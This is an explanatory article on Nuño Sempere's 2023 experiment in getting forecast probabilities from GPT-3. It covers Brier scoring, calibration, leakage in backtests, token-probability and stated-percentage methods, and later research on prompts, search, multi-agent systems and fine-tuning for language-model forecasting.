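# Nuño Sempere's 2023 experiment in getting forecasting probabilities from GPT-3

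## What Sempere set out to do and how a forecast is judged

On 9 February 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere published *Straightforwardly eliciting probabilities from GPT-3*, a short post about getting a language model to estimate the probability of a future event. It appeared on his blog and on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, as a project of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, where he had worked as a researcher. Sempere described two methods, linked to code for both, and listed ideas for further work. One method measures how likely the model is to continue a question with "yes" rather than "no", and the other has the model write out a percentage. He found the resulting probabilities "quite mediocre" and did not take the work further. This was a practised forecaster's impression, given without an accuracy score, so the post does not measure how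 well GPT-3 could forecast.

His forecasting record makes the impression somewhat more credible. He and two teammates won the 2020 and 2021 seasons of CSET-Foretell, a forecasting tournament later renamed INFER. *Team achievements*, the results page of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, lists him second in the platform's all-time ranking as of February 2024. *Forecasting*, Sempere's index of his own work, lists a newsletter on the field and several essays on problems with forecasting platforms and contests.

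### What GPT-3 was, and why anyone would ask it

GPT-3 was a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce a paragraph, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an enormous body of writing, and the model learned a good deal of information about the world because such information helps in predicting the next word. If the model gives "Yes" a 90% probability after a question about an election, that means "Yes" is a likely continuation in writing of that sort. One has to check the figure against results to find out whether it also tracks the candidate's chance of winning.

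GPT-3 also had no access to the news. Its training data ended in June 2021 for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, according to OpenAI, and in October 2019 for the smaller versions. Sempere does not say which version he used, but even the davinci models' data was about twenty months old when he posted. One of his sample questions was whether Vladimir Putin would be President of Russia at the end of 2023. A human forecaster would have started with the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. GPT-3's training data contained nothing about the invasion, and the smaller versions' data also predated the pandemic.

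The main reason to ask a language model for forecasts is that human forecasters are slow and cost money. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this case in *ForecastBench*, a standing test of language models on future events, and their study illustrates it. To get expert predictions on 200 questions, they recruited 39 superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts) for a nine-day exercise and collected about eight forecasts per question. The models in the same test receive 1,000 questions at a time, a number the organisers chose so that no team could answer them by hand in the 24 hours allowed. At that speed, even moderately good probabilities would be useful for the many questions that nobody would convene a panel to answer.

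*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, which OpenAI published in May 2022, gave some reason for hope. It showed that a GPT-3 model could learn to attach a level such as "90% confidence" to its own answers, and that these levels matched fairly well how often the answers were right. However, that model had been trained to do this, and it was rating its own answers rather than predicting the news. Sempere used GPT-3 without further training. He thought methods for getting forecasts from models were useful even while the results were poor, because having them ready might help people notice a little earlier when the models had begun to improve quickly.

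### Questions that somebody can settle

Sempere's methods are for binary (yes-or-no) questions. To score a forecast on one, people need a date by which the answer will be known and a clear rule for deciding it. "At the end of 2023, will Vladimir Putin be President of Russia?" has both. Elsewhere in the post, Sempere words the question more loosely: "Will Putin be the president of Russia in 2023?" Putin held the office when the year began, so on a literal reading the answer was already yes when Sempere posted. Two forecasters who answer 99% and 85% may differ only in how they read the question. Another of his examples, whether there will be a schism in the Catholic Church in 2023, has a date but doesn't define what counts as a schism.

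The usual remedy is to tie the question to a public record. Karger and colleagues generate questions such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date, and take the answer from a database of political conflict. Mistakes still happen. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or in disputed ways, and they cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for questions settled by an automated search tool.

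### Calibration

One can't judge a probability by a single outcome, because an event given a 70% chance should still fail to happen three times in ten. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies over many questions. Of all the events to which a forecaster gave about 70%, about 70% should happen. To check calibration, one sorts the forecasts into bins (everything near 10%, everything near 20% and so on) and compares each bin's probability with the share of its questions that came out yes.

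Good calibration is valuable, but a well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals and 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred does become pope, but she gives no information about which one it will be. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. His calibration is worse, because one in five of his 10% forecasts comes true, or 20%, and none of his 0.5% forecasts do. His forecast is still more useful to someone who wants to know who the next pope will be, because it singles out five likely candidates and the winner is among them.

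### The Brier score

A forecasting score should improve both when the probabilities match how often events happen and when they separate the events that happen from those that don't. Most work on language models as forecasters uses the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a forecast p between 0 and 1 and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, the score is (p − y)². The forecaster's result is the average over all questions, and lower is better.

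| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Someone who answers 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens, so that is the first number to compare any result with. Picking each probability at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, gives a worse expected score of about 0.33. If the event happens, the expected score is the average of (1 − p)² over that range, which is one third; if it doesn't, the average of p² is also one third. A forecaster who scores 0.30 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

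Because the gap is squared, forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. For an event with a true chance of 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 100% and 0.25 for 50%. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, lacks this property because it counts forecasts of 51% and 99% the same.

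The Brier score also ranks the two conclave forecasters correctly. The one who gave every candidate 1% averages 0.0099 over the hundred questions, and the one who picked out front-runners averages about 0.0085.

Both numbers are far below 0.25, even though neither forecaster knew who would win, because ninety-nine of the hundred answers were no and low probabilities nearly always scored well. A forecaster who knows only the base rate b (how often events of a given kind have happened in the past) and always states it can expect a score of b(1 − b), provided the rate holds. That is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. An average of 0.10 may therefore be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another, so averages from different sets are not comparable.

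Mixing easy and hard questions in one set can also make the average Brier score misleading. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin-flip questions averages 0.125. Another, who knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the score on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10, which is a better score. If the rare events are wars and pandemics, one might well prefer the first forecaster. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend reporting calibration and a logarithmic score alongside the Brier score. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, while the Brier penalty is at most 1.

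Brier scores are also reported on two scales. Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for both answers, yes and no, so it gives exactly twice the number in the table. Samotsvety lists Sempere's own Brier score on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, as 0.206 against a median of 0.29, but doesn't state the scale. The doubled scale seems more likely, because on the scale used here a median of 0.29 would be worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Sempere's score is 0.71 times the median on either scale.

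Luck can also produce a good score, particularly when many answers depend on one event. If forecasters were asked in September 2024 about American politics in 2025, an honest one would average over both possible results of the presidential election. A reckless one who assumed a winner and answered every question accordingly would beat the honest one by a wide margin about half the time. Sempere had written about this problem with Alex Lawsen in 2021. Paleka and colleagues cite that work for the finding that contests can reward this kind of gambling even when the questions are unrelated.

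### Leakage

The cleanest test of a forecaster is to ask about future events, wait, and score the answers. Waiting takes months or years, so researchers often run a backtest instead, in which they ask the model to answer already settled questions as if from an earlier date. The risk is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model.

For example, in November 2021 the forecasting platform Metaculus opened a question on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for material on it with a filter meant to exclude anything later than the opening date. The search returned a database of missile launches whose page dated from 2017, which satisfied the filter, but its editors had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016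 article that didn't reveal the answer itself, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. A model that reads either page can copy the answer. A model with no search tool can have the same advantage if its training data runs into 2024, because that data includes the launches.

The effect on scores is large. El Lahib and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 93 questions from 2025 and varied the pages it could read. It scored 0.242 with pages free of later information, about the same as with no pages (0.244), and 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at the outcome or gave it away. They had picked questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the gap would be smaller on an ordinary set. Still, Google's date filter let through a page with the answer for 41% of the 393 questions they checked.

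Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat leaked information as a pull on the forecast towards the true outcome. A leak that pulls the forecast halfway there removes three quarters of the error. If a model would have given 40% without the leak to an event that then happened, its score would have been 0.36. If a half-remembered news report moves that forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09.

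Leaks are also hard to spot from the scores alone. The standard check compares a model's performance on questions settled before its training data ended with its performance on later ones. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions settled after the training data ended. Four of the five failed, even though no outcome could have been in the data. Models have more and fresher information about the months just before their data ends, so they can legitimately forecast the period soon after it better than later periods.

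No training data or web page could contain the answer to Sempere's question about Putin at the end of 2023, because nobody knew it in February. Scoring GPT-3's answer meant waiting for the outcome, so nobody could have calculated its Brier score on 6 February 2023, the date Sempere attached to his verdict.

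## Two ways to get a probability out of GPT-3

### Reading the probability of "yes"

Sempere's first method reads GPT-3's probabilities for the next token. He takes a yes-or-no question and adds the permitted answers in brackets, as in "At the end of 2023, will Vladimir Putin be President of Russia? [Yes/No]". He then looks up the probability the model gives to each of the tokens "Yes", "yes", "No" and "no", instead of letting it write an answer. The capitalized and lowercase spellings are different tokens, so one has to count both for each answer.

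OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs used GPT-3, reported these as log-probabilities. They are negative because the logarithm of any number below 1 is negative, which puzzled one reader of the post, who asked whether they were some other quantity. Raising e to the power of the log-probability gives the probability back. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Log-probability (invented) | Probability |
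|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | −0.6 | 0.549 |
| "yes" | −2.5 | 0.082 |
| "No" | −1.4 | 0.247 |
| "no" | −3.2 | 0.041 |

The probabilities for yes add up to 0.549 + 0.082 = 0.631, and those for no add up to 0.247 + 0.041 = 0.288. The two totals add up to 0.919. Dividing 0.631 by 0.919 gives 0.687, so the forecast is about 69%.

The division leaves out the missing 8%, which belongs to other continuations, such as a line break or "Probably". This matters little here. But if the four tokens had a combined probability of only 3%, the same division would still produce a normal-looking percentage, even though the model was very unlikely to produce any of them. Sempere writes that the comparison "requires a bit of care".

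One could also ask GPT-3 the question 100 times and count the yeses, but Sempere points out that he is not doing this. Counting is slower and adds noise. If the true figure is 69%, a count from 100 answers will typically miss it by four or five percentage points. The noise is a bigger problem for unlikely events. If the model gives yes a probability of 0.2%, 100 answers will contain no yes about four times in five. Reading the token probabilities takes one request and has no sampling error. A commenter on *Getting GPT-3 to predict Metaculus questions*, a post from May 2022, also proposed this calculation, using "Yes" and "No".

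Sempere considered and rejected a related method, which compares the probability of the whole sentence "Putin will be the president of Russia in 2023" with the probability of its negation. If the first were nine times as likely as the second, the forecast would be 90%. However, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The extra word "not" in the negated sentence adds another factor below 1, which might make that sentence systematically less likely regardless of the facts. Sempere also saw no way to get the likelihood of a whole sentence from GPT-3's API.

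Whole sentences have another drawback, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans describe in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. A model's log-probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording. When there are many ways to phrase a claim, each may get a low probability even if the claim is almost certainly true. Adding up the probabilities of all the phrasings is rarely practical. Sempere's "[Yes/No]" greatly reduces this problem by leaving only a few likely ways to answer.

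### Asking for a percentage

The second method has GPT-3 write the probability as text. The simplest prompt is "Will Putin be the president of Russia in 2023? Probability in %:", and the model fills in a number. Sempere found that this did poorly.

He then tried prompt templates, fixed texts with a gap for the question. The one he prints starts by explaining that many good forecasts take two steps: find the base rate, then adjust it slightly for other considerations. A worked example follows, on whether there will be a schism in the Catholic Church in 2023:

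1. There have been around 40 schisms in 2,000 years, or 2% a year.
2. The last 100 years had four, or 4% a year.
3. The baseline is 3%, halfway between the two.
4. The Church in Germany is in dispute with Rome, which raises the figure to 5%.

The template then introduces the user's question as a second example and stops there. GPT-3 continues the text. The most likely continuation has the same form as the first example, so the output usually ends with a percentage that a program can extract.

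Sempere reports that this did "somewhat better" than the bare question. The worked example is reasonable forecasting, although going from 3% to 5% raises the chance by two thirds, which is a lot for a slight adjustment. The difference hardly affects a Brier score at such low probabilities. If the true chance were 3%, a forecast of 5% would add only 0.0004 to the expected score. Errors in recall or arithmetic may matter more in practice, because GPT-3 had to supply the historical counts for each new question from memory and do the division itself. GPT-3 also continues patterns, so a single worked example ending at 5% may bias it towards low answers. Sempere does not report checking for this.

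Sempere gave two objections to the base-rate approach. Some events, such as global nuclear war, have no past cases to count. For others, the past is a poor guide. Virtual-reality headsets had never been widely adopted, but they were getting cheaper and better, so someone who looked only at their history might underestimate their chances. He also listed other templates that might suit such questions.

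Even for his question about Putin, the probability depends on which past years are counted. The Russian presidency changed hands three times in the 31 years from 1992 to 2022, which suggests a 90% chance that the president stays for another year. But 2023 had no presidential election, and in the 25 years without one, the office changed hands only once, when Boris Yeltsin resigned on the last day of 1999, which suggests 96%. The human community forecast on the settled Metaculus question, *On January 1, 2024, will Vladimir Putin be President of Russia?* (2022), was higher still at 99.6%, though this figure is probably from shortly before the answer was known.

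### The verdict and what lay behind it

Sempere applied both methods to questions he calls "SlateStarCodex" and linked to the results in a Google document. Slate Star Codex was the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who now writes Astral Codex Ten. The questions probably came from Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Prediction Contest*, 50 questions Alexander offered as a common standard for comparing forecasters. Sempere doesn't name the contest, but the evidence is consistent with this source. *Register your predictions for 2023*, a post on the EA Forum, lists "Will Vladimir Putin be President of Russia?" among the contest's questions, and the prediction market site Manifold also hosted them.

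Sempere called the results "quite mediocre" and stopped there. He doesn't give a score or say which of the two methods did better, how many questions he used or which answers led him to do so.

Nobody knew the outcomes yet, but if Sempere used the questions from Alexander's contest, he could have compared GPT-3's probabilities with people's. The contest had a "Blind Mode", in which entrants could research each question for at most five minutes and could not look at prediction markets or one another's answers. Alexander planned to release their anonymised forecasts on 10 January. Because these entrants were working quickly from general knowledge, the comparison would have been reasonably fair to a model without access to the news. The questions settled at the start of 2024, so anyone with the probabilities could score them now, although luck could greatly affect a score based on only 50 questions.

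In a reply under the post, one reader reported that a model from the AI company Anthropic, given the same questions and roughly Sempere's prompt, made forecasts much closer to Manifold's prices than GPT-3's were. Adding ten web search results brought the forecasts closer still, but by less than changing the model had, which the reader blamed mainly on unhelpful search results. The reader measured closeness with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In its usual form, for a market price m and a forecast p, it is m ln(m/p) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − p)), which is zero when the two agree.

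The Anthropic model did better with nearly the same prompt, which suggests that much of the trouble came from GPT-3 rather than from Sempere's prompts. This does not show that the Anthropic model was accurate, because the reader gave no figures and market prices are themselves only forecasts.

### Which method works better?

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated probabilities are poorly calibrated, or the reverse, and says every test should make clear which it measures. Most of the early evidence comes from questions with known answers.

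In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model (trained it further) to state a confidence level for its own answers. They trained it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems with GPT-3's answers, setting the confidence level for each to the share of problems of the same type that GPT-3 got right. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 to judge its answers true or false, then read the log-probability of "True", which is close to Sempere's first method.

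Neither approach was better on both sets of questions. Stated confidence did better on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, with a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.337 for the "True" token. On multiplication and division, the token did better, scoring 0.117 against 0.155. Stating the same confidence every time would have scored 0.153 there, slightly better than stated confidence. Part of the difficulty was that the questions with several right answers were much easier for GPT-3 than its training problems, and both approaches were underconfident on them.

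Lin, Hilton and Evans thought rewarding the model according to a proper scoring rule would be more principled, but fine-tuning on examples was easier with OpenAI's tools. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) later tested the reward approach on forecasts. Every version of the model trained this way had a lower Brier score and better calibration than the original on 965 questions not used in training.

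Companies train chat models further on human judgements of their answers, which encourages a model to put most of its probability on the answer people prefer, even when others are plausible. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five such models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on trivia, science and common misconceptions. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. On 1,000 trivia questions, ChatGPT's expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence) was 0.140 for the model's probabilities and 0.068 for stated confidence. The error for stated confidence fell to 0.050 when ChatGPT had to give two possible answers and a probability for each.

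One exception was Anthropic's Claude 1, which did worse on the science questions when it stated its confidence, with an error of 0.265 against 0.216. Several companies didn't release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting the answers, which Sempere had avoided doing. Asking twenty times made no meaningful difference for ChatGPT, so the coarse counting probably doesn't explain the overall result. How far these findings apply to Sempere's experiment depends on which version of GPT-3 he used. The original davinci had no training on human judgements, while OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 to follow instructions.

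Forecasting also differs from trivia in that even an excellent forecaster should give some events a 60% chance, whereas a perfect system would answer every trivia question with 100% confidence. Low confidence on trivia therefore reflects only what the model doesn't know. For that reason, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant comparison. It used 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, all settled between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. For three openly available models, it compared a stated probability with the result of Sempere's formula, which divides the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No".

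| Model | Brier score, stated | Brier score, token | AUC, stated | AUC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.157 | 0.265 | 0.655 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.232 | 0.661 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.222 | 0.633 | 0.619 |

Stated probabilities had the better Brier score every time. With Llama, the token method did worse than answering 50% to everything. But the two methods had nearly the same AUC, shown in the last pair of columns. AUC is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't, and guessing would score 0.5. So the two methods were about equally good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and the token method had worse Brier scores because its probabilities were far too extreme.

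The token method probably gives probabilities near 0% or 100% because Dai and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before answering yes or no. After an argument for yes, the next token is almost certain to be "Yes", however weak the argument. The scores fit this explanation. A forecaster who only says 0% or 100% has a Brier score equal to the share of questions they get wrong, and for all three models the token method's Brier score is within 0.01 of that share.

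GPT-3 answered Sempere's questions without reasoning first, so its token probabilities may have been less extreme than a reasoning model's. So the study is a good reason to ask a modern reasoning model for a percentage, but it doesn't show which method worked better for GPT-3.

The two methods can also be combined. When a model is about to write a percentage, it gives some probability to several numbers. In *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, Soru and Marshall (2025) average all these numbers, weighting each by its token probability. Suppose a model gives "5%" a probability of 0.5, "10%" 0.3 and "20%" 0.2 (again, invented numbers). Its most likely answer is 5%, but the weighted average is 9.5%. The spread of the numbers also roughly indicates how uncertain the model is.

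Soru and Marshall's system had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for plain GPT-4o. It also searched the news and corrected its probabilities using past results, and the test had only 72 events, so one can't tell how much the averaging contributed. Sempere's first method had computed a language model's forecast from log-probabilities almost two years before Soru and Marshall, who believed they were the first to do so.

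### Running the methods today

The second method works with any model that can write a number, but the first needs token probabilities, which some of OpenAI's strongest models no longer provide. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, log-probabilities are available only with reasoning switched off, which is possible in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

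Even an API that offers token probabilities may not return them reliably. The first method needs the probabilities of both "Yes" and "No", so the API has to return at least two candidate tokens. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a March 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5.2 and some later models returned errors when asked for more than one candidate. GPT-5.1 returned up to five. People who run an open model on their own machines can read every token probability, as Dai and colleagues did with Llama and Qwen.

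Researchers can no longer repeat Sempere's experiment on GPT-3 through OpenAI's ordinary service, though the company sometimes arranges private access to a retired model for a customer. In July 2023 OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would retire the GPT-3 models, and it relabelled the text-completion interface they used as "legacy". OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the shutdown date for davinci, text-davinci-003 and the rest as 4 January 2024, three days after the Putin question settled. The closest replacements, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, were due to be shut down on 28 September 2026, and OpenAI no longer lists them among upcoming shutdowns.

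## What became of the improvements he suggested

Sempere listed four ideas for improving GPT-3's forecasts: more prompt templates, letting GPT-3 delegate work to other copies of itself, internet search, and training on the reasoning of good forecasters. Developers have since built versions of all four. They also improved forecasts in two ways he didn't list, by averaging several forecasts and by correcting the result for known biases.

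### More templates

Laplace's rule of succession, another template on Sempere's list, is a partial answer to his objection that global nuclear war has no past cases to count. If an event has happened in s of the last n years, its chance in the next year under the rule is (s + 1)/(n + 2). There was no global nuclear war in the 77 years from 1946 to 2022, so the forecast for 2023 is (0 + 1)/(77 + 2) = 1/79, or about 1.3%.

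The rule starts from the assumption that every annual probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. That assumption strongly affects the estimate until the record is long. After one year without the event, the rule gives a 1/3 chance for the next year, but counting the same year as twelve months gives 48%. The rule also ignores trends, so it doesn't help with Sempere's example of virtual-reality headsets. Ten years without mass adoption would give 1/12, or about 8%, whether or not headsets were getting cheaper.

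Later experiments suggest that a better prompt template usually improves forecasts only slightly. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 questions that settled in December 2024. The control prompt asked only for a percentage. The "Base Rate First" prompt instructed the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events and adjust for the case at hand, which is roughly Sempere's template without the worked example. Compared with the control, it lowered the Brier score (lower is better) by 0.011 in the main analysis, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.016 in a simpler secondary analysis, which was. Both gains are modest, since the models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227. In a second study, a prompt that combined this approach with an instruction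 to reason step by step did no better than the control.

Some prompts made the forecasts less accurate. One that told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting with a probability and revising it as evidence comes in, worsened the Brier score by 0.030. It also produced the forecasts furthest from 50%, at an average distance of 20 percentage points, compared with 13 for the control. The models had no news to read, so they may have had little evidence to justify the extra confidence. But this can't fully explain the worse score, because asking for step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts further from 50% and slightly improved the scores.

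Metaculus has used a more detailed prompt for its own forecasting bots since 2024, with small changes. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran it on 65 bots. The prompt supplies the question, some background, the rules for settling it, a summary of recent news and the date. Before giving a percentage, the model has to write down:

1. how much time is left until the answer is known;
2. what the outcome will be if nothing changes;
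3. a scenario that leads to No;
4. a scenario that leads to Yes.

The Metaculus prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. It contains no mention of base rates, which Sempere's template has the model estimate by counting past cases. The status quo also gives the model a starting point, but doesn't require past cases. For a question about nuclear war, the status quo is no war, and the model has to choose how far to move from 0%. The Metaculus prompt also includes current news, which Sempere's template did not.

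Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, automated the search for a better prompt. His program wrote 25 prompts, kept the five best, and altered and combined them until it had tested 100. He scored the bots by how well they matched the Metaculus community's forecasts, on a scale where answering 50% on every question earns 0 and a perfect match earned 38.8. On new questions, the better of two optimised prompts raised the score of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, from −6.4 to 11.7, still below the 15.0 that the full-sized GPT-4.1 had scored with the ordinary prompt. Optimising the prompt raised GPT-4.1's score to 21.5 but didn't help DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

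Even the gain for GPT-4.1 didn't carry over to real outcomes. In a synthesis of 11 of its own analyses, Metaculus (2026) reports that the optimised prompt averaged 2.76 points a question in the autumn 2025 tournament, while the ordinary one averaged 4.71. Metaculus concludes that prompting alone can't make a weaker model as good as the leading ones. It also found that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did worse in both its rounds of prompt optimisation, though the samples were small.

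The synthesis contains one result that seems to favor base rates. Among the prize winners of the autumn 2025 tournament, bots that calculated base rates explicitly tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.38 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). About 40% of the top 15 winners did this, compared with 7% of the lower half. But the next survey, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, which covers spring 2026, gives a correlation of only 0.02. Base rates may still help, since a bot maker can calculate them badly, but the surveys don't establish that they do.

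### GPT consulting GPT

Sempere's second idea was to have GPT-3 split a question into parts, give them to other instances of itself and combine the answers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had proposed a general scheme of this kind, and the research lab Ought was working on tools for it. Sempere thought GPT-3's reasoning was too poor for "a game of telephone with itself", since each step would pass on the previous step's errors.

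Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a modern system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which models do consult one another. It works as follows:

1. Ten agents, each a language model with a search tool, research the same question independently. Each chooses its own searches, reads the results, decides what to look up next and finally gives a probability.
2. A supervisor, also a language model, reads the agents' reasoning and looks for disagreements, for example over the correct base rate.
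3. The supervisor runs its own searches to settle them.
4. It writes a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast only if the confidence is high, and otherwise takes the average of the ten.
5. A formula moves the resulting probability away from 50%.

Alur and colleagues compared several ways of turning ten forecasts into one on 498 questions from ForecastBench, before applying the formula.

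| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Pick one forecast at random | 0.1182 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Take the average | 0.1140 |
| A supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

Sempere's worry was partly right, even for models far better than GPT-3. A model that only read the other forecasts did worse than simple arithmetic because it gave too much weight to outliers. Once it could check facts, the supervisor beat the average by only 0.0015, a small improvement for the added complexity.

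The AIA system gives every agent the whole question, whereas Sempere wanted to divide the work. A system from the company Cassi is closer to his idea. It generates sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves recent material and filters it. Several models make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce the final number. Cassi's system was at the top of the tournament leaderboard in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). That ranking is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the sub-questions contribute.

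Many bot makers are sceptical of elaborate designs. "Simplicity beats complexity" is the first theme in *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers* (2026), a collection of 37 survey answers, though few respondents had run controlled tests. In two small trials, Metaculus gave copies of a model different personalities and averaged their forecasts, with little or no improvement.

### Internet search

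Sempere expected search to be an "easy win" and suggested summarising Wikipedia pages or Google News articles. Search proved a large win, but took some work. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built an early version in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). A model wrote search queries, GPT-3.5 discarded irrelevant articles and summarised the others, and the 15 most relevant summaries went to GPT-4. On 914 questions, this lowered GPT-4's Brier score from 0.206 to 0.186.

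Search had a much larger effect when the AIA system was tested on live questions. Over a week in August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the system with and without search on prediction markets that were still open, while blocking its access to market prices. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without, which was worse than answering 50% every time. Without search, it was probably relying confidently on facts that had changed since its training. Leakage can't explain the result, because nobody knew the outcomes when the forecasts were made. All 64 markets closed within eleven days of the forecasts, when recent news matters most, so the gap would likely be smaller on longer-range questions.

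On the older ForecastBench questions, search improved the score only from 0.1230 to 0.1140. The agent scored 0.1140 when it chose each query after reading earlier results, and 0.1174 when it used the same search provider with three queries fixed at the start. With a second provider, these methods scored 0.1182 and 0.1217 respectively, the latter barely better than no search.

This helps explain why some earlier studies found no benefit from search. Alur and colleagues also blame the common practice of including market prices in the prompt, since a price already reflects the news, but their own figures support this only weakly. On questions from prediction markets, search lowered the Brier score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it. The price therefore replaced little of what a good search added, and poor searching seems the better explanation for the earlier results.

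The choice of search provider matters less than one might expect. Metaculus compares bots by a peer score, which is positive when a bot gave the actual outcome a higher probability than its competitors typically did. A score of 10 means a probability about a tenth higher, such as 55% instead of 50%. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used DeepSeek-R1 with different search arrangements. The bot using Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.47 and the one using the news service AskNews averaged 3.23, but the margins of error were several times the difference. No provider had a consistent lead over three earlier seasons either. The AskNews bot also scored higher than a bot with no research, but their margins of error overlapped, so the very large effect of search in the AIA test doesn't appear everywhere.

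### Training on forecasts

Sempere's last suggestion was to collect 100 to 1,000 forecasting questions worked through by good forecasters, and fine-tune a model on their reasoning. Halawi and colleagues also used good reasoning as training data, but had models write it. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in various ways to forecast questions with known answers, which produced 73,632 pieces of reasoning. They kept those whose forecasts had a better Brier score than the human crowd's, and fine-tuned GPT-4 on 6,000 of them.

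Selecting forecasts this way can favor extreme ones. If the crowd said 60% and the event happened, every higher forecast beats the crowd's, and a forecast of 99% beats it by more than one of 70%. Halawi and colleagues therefore discarded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, and trained the model to give the average of its own forecast and the crowd's. In this example, a forecast of 70% would become a target of 65%.

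Adding the trained model to the system improved its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the gain from search. The human crowd scored 0.149. GPT-3.5, a close successor of the model Sempere used, scored 0.183 with training and search, about the same as GPT-4 with search alone. Without either, GPT-3.5 had been at best slightly better than answering 50%. So Sempere's third and fourth suggestions together might have made a model of GPT-3's generation fairly useful. But he couldn't have trained one this way in February 2023, because the training examples came partly from GPT-4, which OpenAI released a month later.

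More recent projects dispense with example reasoning. The model makes forecasts on questions that have already settled, and the training rewards it according to the outcomes. Metaculus cites three such models in its synthesis:

- Foresight-32B, from the company Lightning Rod, scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions kept out of its training. Qwen3-235B, a model about seven times its size with no such training, scored 0.211.
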